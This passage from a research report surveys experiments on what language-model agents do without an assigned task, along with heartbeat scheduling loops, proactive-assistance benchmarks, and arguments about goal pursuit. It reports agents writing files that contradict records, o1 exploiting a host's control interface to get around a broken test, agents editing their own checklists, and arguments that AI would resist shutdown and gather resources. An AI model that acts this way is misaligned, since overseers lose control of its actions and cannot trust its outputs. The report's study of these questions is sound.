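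In the folder without office records, only 1.2% of runs contained such a statement. The office files may prompt more of them because they describe work that belongs to somebody, with procedures and deadlines, which makes it more natural to ask who is in charge. Only 0.8% of runs included a statement that the files should stay unchanged, so respect for other people's files explains little of the inactivity, at least by the agents' own account. In about half of all open-ended runs, the agents wrote no file and gave neither reason.

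Kozachek and Srivastava later added 600 runs with a more pointed prompt: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the ten models behaved almost as they had before. In 59% of their runs the agent named at least one of the problems planted in the records, but in only 3.1% did it work on one. These models often noticed a problem without acting on it, somewhat like the patients with auto-activation deficit, and an explicit task was usually enough to get them working.

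The tenth model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 because the supplier no longer offered the older version. It worked on a planted problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% of them it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Every agent in Szeider's experiment was active, while four-fifths of Kozachek and Srivastava's runs were idle. The choice of models explains some of this difference, since Szeider used large commercial systems and Kozachek and Srivastava included several small ones. It can't explain all of it, because both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. That model was active in all three of its runs in Szeider's experiment but productive in only a third of its runs with the office files.

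The two experiments' measures of activity differ even more than their models. Szeider's three groups don't include one for doing nothing, so an agent that spent ten cycles pondering its identity counted as active. In the other experiment, an agent that did the same for 50 turns would have counted as idle unless it wrote a file. Most of that experiment's idle runs would probably count as active by Szeider's standard, because the agents were reading and commenting on what they read.

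The available actions also mattered. Szeider's agents had nothing to read beyond the prompt and the text that they and the operator had written, so continuing meant writing something new. Agents with an office full of files could use up their turns opening them, but this probably isn't the main reason for their low output, because the models produced about as little in the folder with only a few files. Szeider's loop also had no equivalent of "finish", so an agent that considered its work complete would be called again.

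Szeider's prompt was also much more demanding than the one-sentence prompts. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", with instructions that all activity "must originate from you" and that the agent "must proactively choose what to explore". No experiment has varied the model, the tools, the measure and the prompt one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement each explains.

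### Is "do what you want" an instruction?

"Do what you want" doesn't specify a task. A person who hears it at the start of a free afternoon may take a nap. For a language model, though, the message is close to a request, because the model has to output something in reply and developers have trained it to be helpful to whoever is writing. The model may therefore treat the permission as a demand that it do something.

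Szeider's prompt removes the ambiguity by openly demanding that the agents do something. They chose their own topics, including ants and the Ship of Theseus, but the prompt required them to start some kind of exploration. His results are therefore poor evidence that these models would have started anything without the demand, though they are good evidence of what the models choose when they have to choose. The prompt "You have no assigned task." is a better test of whether they would start something on their own, because it only describes the situation.

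Kozachek and Srivastava tested how much the exact wording matters by running two of their models with four rewordings of the open-ended prompts. Each model kept to the same type of result, with Llama writing boilerplate and Qwen mostly reading, but the rates varied widely. Llama was productive in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the set of files. With the college's files, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under "Do what you want", but in 0% and 100% of runs under two other sentences that also left the choice to the agent.

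Each of these percentages comes from only 10 or 15 runs. When the researchers repeated one of the original prompts word for word, Llama's rate on the city's files rose from 53% to 100%. Some of the apparent effect of the wording may therefore be chance.

A prompt may also reduce activity. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them a task. The agents used models from early 2026 and were built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that calls the model on a schedule as well as when a message arrives. OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, included the line "You have no independent goals", and instructed it to stay silent unless addressed. At first the agents mainly replied to people and to one another. In late April the team deleted those passages and told the agents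 that they were artificial life in the real world. The number of messages the agents sent unprompted then rose steeply, and these came to make up most of the total.

The team made several other changes during the experiment, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new prompt from behavior that would have emerged anyway. Besides lifting a ban, the new prompt gave the agents a role in which activity is expected. Other programs in the system fed the agents reflective questions and lists of things they could do next. The count of spontaneous messages is also rough, because it could include slow replies. A message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes.

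Some of what the agents did was far from anything the researchers had asked for. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another compiled its essays into a book and sold one copy for $5. It also built a small game, but largely because a stranger on a forum had suggested it. Each call to the model reduced the agents' budget, and the researchers hoped the agents would earn enough to keep running, but none did. Masumori and colleagues concluded that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding and solving problems for its own benefit.

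A fairer test of initiative would use the same model throughout, present doing nothing on equal terms with every other action, and vary the prompt in small steps from forbidding activity to requiring it. This would show how much encouragement a model needs before it starts something. None of the experiments here ran such a test. An empty prompt wouldn't be a neutral baseline, because the model's response would still depend on how its training had handled empty prompts.

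### Agents with time off

Small models tend to choose very ordinary tasks when left to choose their own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), a paper from a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B. The researchers instructed it to propose a task whenever the user hadn't given it one, solve the task, and save anything worth keeping to a file. Over repeated runs without supervision, it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs that test whether a number is a perfect square. The researchers note that such exercises are common in models' training text.

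The agent repeated tasks because it sometimes failed to record that it had finished one, or recorded the answer without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, what it had done and the outcome together. If a user asked for something more original, the agent adjusted its next choice but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

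Nachkov and colleagues also encouraged curiosity in the prompt, telling the agent to explore its surroundings and read the files there. The agent didn't look around without that encouragement, but when it did explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files, much as Kozachek and Srivastava's agents did.

Larger models with more tools have spent whole weeks without an assigned goal. The website AI Digest runs the AI Village, where models from several companies each use a computer and share a group chat. The organisers usually set a goal, such as raising money for charity, but between May and October 2025 they also announced several holidays and free weeks. A language model wrote the published summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain errors, so the details are less certain than in the other experiments.

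According to these summaries, the agents never just waited for the next goal. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that during the May holiday, o3 immediately began a scavenger hunt for odd Wikipedia articles, and the group wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction story. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that during a free week in August, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, while Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that it would document faults in the platform. Most of the faults the agents recorded that week were probably their own mistakes.

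The agents also kept pursuing old goals during their time off. The July holiday followed a competition to sell merchandise, and the agents spent it trying to fix their shops, which offered each T-shirt in only one size. Before a free week in December, the organiser asked them to pick something entirely new and to note this in their memories (AI Digest, 2025). An agent with a memory can thus have unfinished work even when it has no current task, which makes it hard to tell whether it is showing initiative or continuing what it was doing before.

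The organiser's messages also prompted the agents to act. At the start of one August holiday, he suggested that they look around Twitter and think about their next goal. In October, he wrote that he wouldn't give them a goal but encouraged each of them to choose one (AI Digest, 2025), which made choosing a goal the task. The agents could also read one another's messages, so a single active agent could have led the others to act.

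### Models left to talk to each other

Another way to withhold a task is to connect two models and let each reply to the other. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that two copies of the model, left to talk with very little prompting, nearly always began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Later in the conversations, they usually thanked each other and used spiritual or poetic language. This is consistent with Szeider's table, in which the next version of Opus philosophised in all three runs.

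In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models discuss 20 controversial topics. When a model talked to a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a pattern that depended on the model, not the topic. In mixed pairs, some models pulled their partners towards their own style. Claude Haiku did so strongly, and its partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Because the models were given topics, this experiment was less open-ended than Anthropic's.

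*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes an experiment with almost no prompting to act. Two models received an opening sentence and then only each other's replies, with no instructions and no memory. They kept replying but didn't start anything that resembled a project. Many of the conversations became repetitive after a number of steps and stayed that way. The experimenters limited each reply to 50 tokens, which often cut sentences short, and longer replies might have changed that repetition.

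An agent that works alone can get caught in the same way, because its own output becomes part of its input. A model with a slight tendency to reflect on itself receives more and more reflection as input, and a model that has just re-read a file receives a transcript full of re-reading. Some differences between models could therefore have started small and grown over the run.

### Do more capable models find more to do?

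In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly models explore when they have no task. They placed each model in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a game about crafting objects. The model had up to 100 steps to explore freely and gather useful information. The team had listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover in each world, and they scored each model by the share it found.

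Qwen2.5 7B found 22.2% on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%. To test whether the exploration was useful, the team gave each model's findings to the same small model and had it attempt tasks in those worlds. Claude's findings raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while Qwen's lowered it by 0.7. Because the prompt told the models to explore, this measures how well they carry out a vague assignment, and a model could do very well without any tendency to start exploring unasked.

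Agents trained to complete tasks were not necessarily good at exploring. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B further with rewards for completing tasks, its exploration score fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. It also stopped after about 9 steps on average, compared with 50 before the training. The score of a slightly newer Qwen model fell by about as much, from 28.5% to 18.8%. Agents that were also rewarded for exploring explored more than those trained on tasks alone.

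Kozachek and Srivastava provide one rough comparison between successive versions of a model. When they repeated "Do what you want." with the city's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a file with checkable contents in 87% of 15 runs, compared with 80% for Claude Sonnet 4. The share of runs with a file that contradicted the records rose from 13% with Sonnet 4 to 40% with Sonnet 4.5. The two versions ran through different software, which may account for some of the change.

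There appear to be no published tests of how models released since mid-2026 behave without a task. The older models differed so much from one another that it is unsafe to assume the newer ones would behave like any of them.

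## What makes today's agents start work by themselves?

To see what a model would do without a task, Szeider had to write a program that kept calling it. Many people now run such a program on their own computers because they want an assistant that notices an urgent email before they ask about it. A trigger, such as the clock, a new file or the user's absence from the keyboard, wakes the program. The program collects the text the model needs, such as standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and recent changes, and asks the model whether anything needs doing. If the model requests an action, an agent loop carries it out. The model may also write to the user or report that nothing needs doing. The program then waits for the next trigger.

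### A check every half hour

OpenClaw, the program on which Masumori and colleagues built their OpenLife agents, has a name for this cycle, the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Each time, the program sends the model a fixed instruction, as though the user had typed it, to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and follow it strictly. The file is a short checklist, which might include looking for urgent email and checking in with the agent's owner during the day. If nothing needs attention, the model is supposed to take the null action by replying with a set code, which the program discards.

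A user who hears nothing from OpenClaw all day can't tell whether the model ran. It may have run and found nothing, or it may have written an alert that never left the program, because the default setting doesn't send heartbeat messages to any outside channel. The program may also have skipped the call, as it does outside the hours the user has set, while other scheduled work is running, when no item on the checklist is due, or when the checklist file exists but is empty. If the user deletes the file, the program calls the model anyway and leaves it to decide what to do.

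Heartbeats cost money even when nothing happens. A call that includes the full conversation history can use about 100,000 tokens, so 48 calls a day would use 4.8 million. Starting each heartbeat with a blank history reduces a call to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day. But this cheaper setting also limits what the agent can start, because without the history it can't notice a job left unfinished in yesterday's conversation unless the checklist or another file mentions it.

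Events can wake the agent between heartbeats. For example, a long background job can trigger an early heartbeat when it finishes, so that the agent notices the result. A person or another program can also trigger one with a command.

The fixed message used to tell the agent to consider outstanding tasks and to check on its human sometimes during the day, according to a January version of OpenClaw's documentation, *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). The later message drops both requests and adds "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." An agent with the same timer and model now has much less reason to start something that isn't on its checklist.

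OpenAI has built two versions of the cycle into ChatGPT. In January 2025 it introduced scheduled tasks, which carry out a request at a time the user chooses. Pulse, which followed in September 2025, does overnight research on topics from the user's past chats and presents the results in the morning. Both run on a timer, but Pulse takes much of its content from memory rather than from an instruction.

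### Work while the user is away

GenericAgent, which appeared in April 2026, can look for work when nobody has given it any. It uses a language model to operate a computer, a browser and a phone. In its reflect mode, a small script regularly checks whether some condition is met. If so, the script sends the agent a message, which the agent handles like any other task. The default script does this every six minutes, and its message directs the agent to a written procedure for exploration.

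The procedure has the agent plan first and carry out the plan the next time it wakes. To plan, the agent consults a list of its skills, sorted into categories such as web automation and data processing, and gives each possible task a score:

*S* = 0.3*B* + 0.2*D* + 0.3*U* + 0.2*I*

*B* is high when the task would add to a category with few skills, and *D* is high when it would improve a skill the agent uses often. The program computes both from the list. The language model estimates the task's practical value, *U*, and its novelty, *I*, on a scale from 1 to 10.

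For *B*, the program divides the number of skills in the category by one more than the average number per category, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 10. Values below zero count as zero. If categories have nine skills on average, a category with two skills scores 10 × (1 − 2/10) = 8, and one with nine scores 1. A category with few skills keeps its higher score until the agent fills it, whatever tasks a user gives. *B* therefore works as a drive, though a weak one, since it contributes less than a third of the total weight, while half of the weight depends on the model's own estimates.

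The developers describe one night when the script woke the agent because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Over about 15 rounds, the agent scanned the computer's network ports and found a stock-trading program occupying 939 of them at three in the morning. It wrote three small monitoring tools, summarised what it found on technology websites, and discovered two known security flaws in an installed software package. It also noticed and fixed inconsistent names among its own history files.

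Nobody asked the agent for a port scan that night, but the developers had given it patrol routines and a policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance. Nearly everything it did fell into one of those categories. The policy ruled out payments, publishing anything and destructive changes. So the agent mostly chose particular jobs within kinds of work that people had already approved. The developers picked this session from more than 500 to show the system's range, so a typical night may be duller. They also haven't shown that the user needed any of this work. GenericAgent is meant to learn to avoid unneeded work by lowering the weight of a term in the score when it leads to tools that nobody uses, but the developers say they lack the long-term data to tell whether it does.

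### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and drew many agents running on OpenClaw. Within days, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, announcing a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many readers took this as a sign of what agents do when left to themselves.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the heartbeat to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post immediately will break that rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, which gives 0 for a perfectly regular account. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

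Of the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times over two weeks, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six themes that attracted wide attention and found that none began with a clearly regular account. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

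Irregular timing is weaker evidence of human involvement than these figures suggest. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that strict regularity reveals automation, but lists many reasons besides human involvement why an agent might post off schedule. For example, it may be replying to a mention, its laptop may have shut down, or its owner may have run out of tokens. An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post.

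These reasons can be enough to change how an agent is classified. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time scores about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even though nobody prompted it. Random silence of this kind can't push the score above 1, but a single long gap can. If an agent posts every four hours for 20 intervals and then doesn't post for 44 hours because its owner's laptop is off, its score exceeds 1.4 and it counts as human-influenced.

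Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which people had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes as confirmation that people returned first. But Li also reports that autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% over the first few days, and attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming before their owners did, without manual setup. These explanations contradict each other, although the two figures cover different periods and could both be right.

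*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) also found signs of heavy automation, such as an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, but did not verify that the accounts were non-human. So people probably prompted much of what made Moltbook famous, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share.

Even a perfect test of timing would reveal only what triggered a post, and a spammer's script can run as regularly as an agent's heartbeat. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write files specifying their agents' beliefs, personality, posting rules and topics. In the experiment described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a scheduler woke agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes and had them work through a seven-step list, beginning with replies to comments on their own posts. Li's method would probably class these agents as autonomous if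 they posted each time, even though their instructions told them to "do ALL of these steps in order".

### When is help worth the interruption?

An assistant that wakes every half hour often has to act on a guess about what its user wants. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz treated this as a problem in decision theory. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. Such a program estimates the probability *p* that the user wants help, given what it can observe, and then compares the expected utility of acting with that of waiting.

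Suppose help is worth 10 when the user wants it and −5 when the user doesn't, and waiting is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of acting is then:

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

This is above zero when *p* is greater than one third, so it can be right for the program to act even when its guess is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for unwanted help is 40, because the program might send an email that can't be recalled, the expression becomes 50*p* − 40 and the threshold rises to 0.8.

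Waiting can also do harm. Let *B* be how much better acting is than waiting when the user wants help, and *C* how much worse it is when the user doesn't. The program should act when *p*, the probability that the user wants help, is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If silence would make the user miss a flight, a loss of 20, then *B* is 30. With *C* at 5, the threshold falls to one seventh.

LookOut could also ask before acting. Suppose asking has a utility of 7 when the user wants help and −1 when the user doesn't, so its expected utility is 8*p* − 1. The table compares the three options.

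| Probability that help is wanted | Wait | Ask first | Act, if a mistake costs 5 | Act, if a mistake costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −35 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −15 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 5 |

With these numbers, asking is best between 0.125 and about 0.57 when the penalty for a mistake is 5, and up to about 0.93 when the penalty is 40. Timing also matters. LookOut waited longer before speaking when an email was long, to give the person time to read it.

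The rule requires a good estimate of *p* and a numerical value for annoyance. A heartbeat prompt provides neither. It has the model check whether anything needs attention and leaves the threshold to the model's training. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit threshold. The agent estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it, and speaks only if the second is high enough. The threshold depends on how bad false alarms and missed chances to help would be, and it rises when the user seems less likely to need help. If the estimated probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, the agent uses more computation before deciding.

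### Joining a conversation

In a group chat, a program also has to decide whether it has anything to add. Inner Thoughts, a system that Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, prepares remarks while other people are talking. When a new message arrives or the conversation pauses, the system retrieves relevant memories and has a language model draft several possible thoughts, which the other participants don't see. The model then rates how strong a reason the agent has to express each one, based on factors such as its relevance and whether it fills a gap in the conversation. If a thought scores high enough, the agent says it at a suitable moment. Otherwise, the agent can keep it for later. Lowering the required score makes the agent talk more.

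Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, object that this reduces motivation to a single number. They would rather have the agent track several simulated needs and choose among actions that include remaining silent. A single number is enough to decide whether to speak now, as Horvitz's rule shows, but it doesn't record the reason for speaking. If a correction and a comforting remark both score 4 out of 5, a designer can't reduce corrections by raising the threshold without also losing some comforting remarks.

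### How often do assistants interrupt for nothing?

A false-alarm rate is how often an assistant steps in when no help is needed. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) comes close to measuring it, in an experiment where people and language models watched a student work on 30 brain teasers and could intervene. The models intervened on 94% of the questions, typically about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened on 74%, typically about three quarters of the way through. On the six questions the student would have solved alone, the models intervened 72% of the time and people 37%.

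When the models had full information, their rate of stepping in on those six questions fell to zero, while the human rate stayed at about 40%. So the models can hold back when they know the student will succeed, but when they are unsure, they behave as if an unneeded hint does very little harm. People may have had other reasons to step in, such as a student heading for the right answer by a poor route.

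More reasoning doesn't always make a model better at judging when a user needs help. *ProAgentBench* (2026) includes a case in which a user had several browser tabs open and needed nothing. The model correctly answered that no help was needed when asked directly, but when asked to reason step by step, it speculated that so many tabs might cause information overload and concluded that the user might need assistance.

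In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models as personal assistants. Each model received a sequence of events in a simulated person's life and could search that person's email, calendar, chats, files and other records. It then took one action or none. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the responses. The table gives percentages of each model's 800 responses.

| Model | Did not intervene | Intervened too early | Did too much | Acceptable |
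|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.4 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 55.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9 | 23.9 | 18.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.6 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 41.5 |
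| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 30.4 |

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.2% of those came too early, did too much, or both. The two best models left the user alone most often. At 623 moments given to both Gemini models, the older one intervened 28.9 percentage points more often. It made acceptable interventions 5.9 points more often but showed acceptable restraint 20.7 points less often. Restraint was sometimes a mistake, though. Qwen3.5 9B held back in a fifth of its responses, and the annotators thought it should have helped in nearly half of those.

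Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated before it held back. It ran an average of 16.7 commands before the silences that annotators accepted, slightly more than before its accepted interventions. Annotators also accepted 59.0% of reminders when the model had read something in the person's files or databases, compared with 40.8% when it hadn't. In one scenario, the stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers", and Qwen3.8 27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotators judged excessive.

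The figures for acting too early are shares of all responses, not only of the moments when silence was right, so they aren't strictly false-alarm rates. Each scenario also contains a need that its designers planted, whereas most half-hours in ordinary life contain nothing worth reporting. Suppose an agent checks every half-hour, or 48 times a day, and two of those checks turn up something useful, which it reports. With a false-alarm rate of only 10%, it would also send 4.6 unneeded messages a day, so just 30% of its messages would be useful. That is below the one-third threshold in Horvitz's rule when unwanted help carries a penalty of 5. At the 72% rate from the tutoring experiment, it would send about 33 unneeded messages a day.

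### Where the choice of activity comes from

In the HALO test, the models had the same tools and faced the same kinds of events, but Claude Opus 5.5 left the user alone in almost a third of its responses and Qwen3.8 27B hardly ever did. The trigger started both models, and most of the difference in what they did next must have come from the models themselves. With OpenClaw, a new sentence in the prompt can stop an agent from resuming old tasks while the timer keeps running. GenericAgent's next project depends partly on the skills already in its memory.

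An agent can also write part of its own prompt. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent can edit its heartbeat checklist if the user asks it to, and users can add a standing line telling it to replace the list when it goes stale. Half an hour later, the timer wakes the model with an instruction to follow the checklist strictly, including any items the agent added. A person gave the original permission, but the agent may then be following a list that nobody else has read.

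## Does skill at long tasks bring goal pursuit with it?

A checklist can specify a small job such as looking for urgent email, but it can't specify how to cure a disease, because most of the steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The person or machine doing the work has to keep deciding what to try next. Some researchers conclude that any machine able to finish such a job will pursue goals, even if nobody built a drive into it.

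### Steering around obstacles

The best-known version of this argument is in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), by Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was replying to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. He answered that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

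Long real-world tasks keep running into unforeseen problems. A system that changed its target at every setback would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about the system's feelings or internal mechanism. He writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

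The ability to recover from surprises helps on short jobs and is almost essential on long ones. Suppose each step of a job has a 5% chance of a surprise that stops any system unable to recover. A system that can't recover finishes a 10-step job about 60% of the time, but a 100-step job only 0.6% of the time. A system that recovers from 95% of surprises finishes the short job 98% of the time and the long one 78% of the time.

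Wanting, in Soares's behaviorist sense, is nearly the same as having a goal, as defined earlier, and it comes in degrees. A thermostat, for example, can cope with an open window but not with a cut wire. Soares also argues that a system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. He warns that if a machine has the wrong goals and is very good at removing obstacles, it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

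Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask which jobs would require this kind of tenacity. They concede that simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease. They think curing cancer is more likely to need a deep understanding of biology, and that curing aging would need a dogged, strategic system. They expect AI companies to keep pursuing harder problems and so to build increasingly driven machines.

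Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this has already happened, citing a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found an unprotected control interface on the machine hosting the test, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text. They emphasize that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to be a hacker.

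*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) suggests that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and describes small tests of each. Models' scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Soares would expect these correlations, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the adaptability result is weak evidence that adaptability in particular makes long tasks possible.

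### Goals that end with the task

A navigation app also routes around obstacles. If a driver heading to the airport misses a turn or a road is closed, the app works out another route. But it would do the same for any other destination, and it stops as soon as the driver cancels the trip.

Critics of Soares argue that a language model that can work out which action would best achieve one outcome can usually do so for a different outcome, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the goal. They say the frightening scenarios require a machine with goals that people can't change by changing the prompt, and that persistence at an assigned task isn't evidence of such goals. Soares's defenders reply that a goal set by a prompt is still a goal, and that whether people can see and control it is a separate question. The defenders are right that it is still a goal, but if the model has that goal only during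 the task, skill at long tasks gives no reason to expect the model to act between tasks.

Critics also point out that a system can plan without acting. A chess program looks many moves ahead but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. Perhaps a machine could likewise write a plan for curing a disease and leave people to follow it.

A complete plan would be far too long. If a project involves 20 experiments in a row and each has three possible results, the plan has to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results. In practice, the planner has to work out the next step after each result. It still doesn't need a goal that lasts from one step to the next, because a person or a simple loop can keep asking it what to do.

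Training could reinforce this separation. Suppose people rate each hour of a model's work by how useful it looks for a six-month project. The model may then learn to produce steps that people rate highly, without any tendency to bring about the final result. It is unclear whether it would do as well as a model trained on final results, since people can't always recognize which hour's work will help months later.

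The larger system of planner, loop and human helpers does have a goal, in Soares's sense, while the project lasts. Whether skill at long tasks brings goal pursuit with it therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as with the arguments about input and internal state. A review posted under Soares's essay adds that even a system with its own long-term goal might also have a strong tendency to act with integrity, which could override the goal when the two conflict.

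### A consistent machine can do nothing

Another argument for goal pursuit starts from consistency. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap her drink for one she prefers. A trader can sell her three swaps in a row, taking three pennies and leaving her with the drink she started with. Mathematicians have proved, in results often called coherence theorems, that an agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. Some people inferred that advanced AI would stop making such costly mistakes and would therefore be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

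Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected the inference. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez reduces his objection to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The first premise is easy to prove. A utility function can assign 1 to the history of everything a system actually did and 0 to every other possible history. The system then did exactly what a perfect maximizer of that function would have done. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* contains the same construction. The construction works just as well for a machine that never moves, and no trader can take money from that machine because it never trades.

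The construction depends on assigning utility to whole histories, including the machine's own movements. If only final results count, the theorems rule out some behavior, such as a machine paying to end up back where it started. They still allow it to do nothing, since it may be indifferent between results or prefer things as they are.

Fernandez considers Shah's argument sound but incomplete. Grace replies that behavior the theorems permit "may still be discouraged by them". Suppose an assistant uses an hour of computing time to save $1 on Monday and pays $50 to save an hour on Tuesday. If its developers correct this by making it trade time for money at a consistent rate, its choices will look more like the pursuit of a single outcome. This pressure could be strong for systems that are already using time and money, but an idle machine has made no inconsistent purchases for anyone to correct.

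### Keeping going and getting started

Soares's argument is about what keeps an activity going once it has begun. In the o1 test, OpenAI's instruction started the activity, and the model's training explains why it kept going when the server was missing. A system could be extremely good at persisting with a task and still never start one without an instruction.

Long tasks require a limited kind of initiative. An instruction to cure Alzheimer's disease takes a few words and leaves the system to choose years of experiments. The model o1 scanned a network and started a new server without being asked to do either. As instructions become vaguer and jobs longer, the system decides more of what to do, although all of it still serves something that a person asked for.

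This difference is easy to miss because people use the word "driven" for both. The agents that kept re-reading the office records show that a program can also keep going without pursuing much of anything. Persistence in Soares's sense needs a target, and he doesn't explain in his argument how a system without a target would acquire one.

### Means that suit almost any end

A system with a goal may begin activities that look unrelated to it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from interference, and acquire resources, whatever they were built to do. For example, a chess machine would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In this report's terms they are instrumental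 goals, since the system pursues them only as a means to something else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence. He listed five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping its goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. He therefore inferred that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

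In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model mathematically why an agent would seek resources. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility for the final state of each one. The agent can use resources from one region to act in another, and it picks the sequence of actions with the highest total utility. Extra resources never reduce its options, so if the best plan needs resources, the agent will take them from a region it doesn't care about, unless taking them uses up too many resources. Building solar panels, for instance, uses energy at first, but the panels later replace it. In this model, the agent leaves people alone only if its utility function gives some weight to the state of the region where they live.

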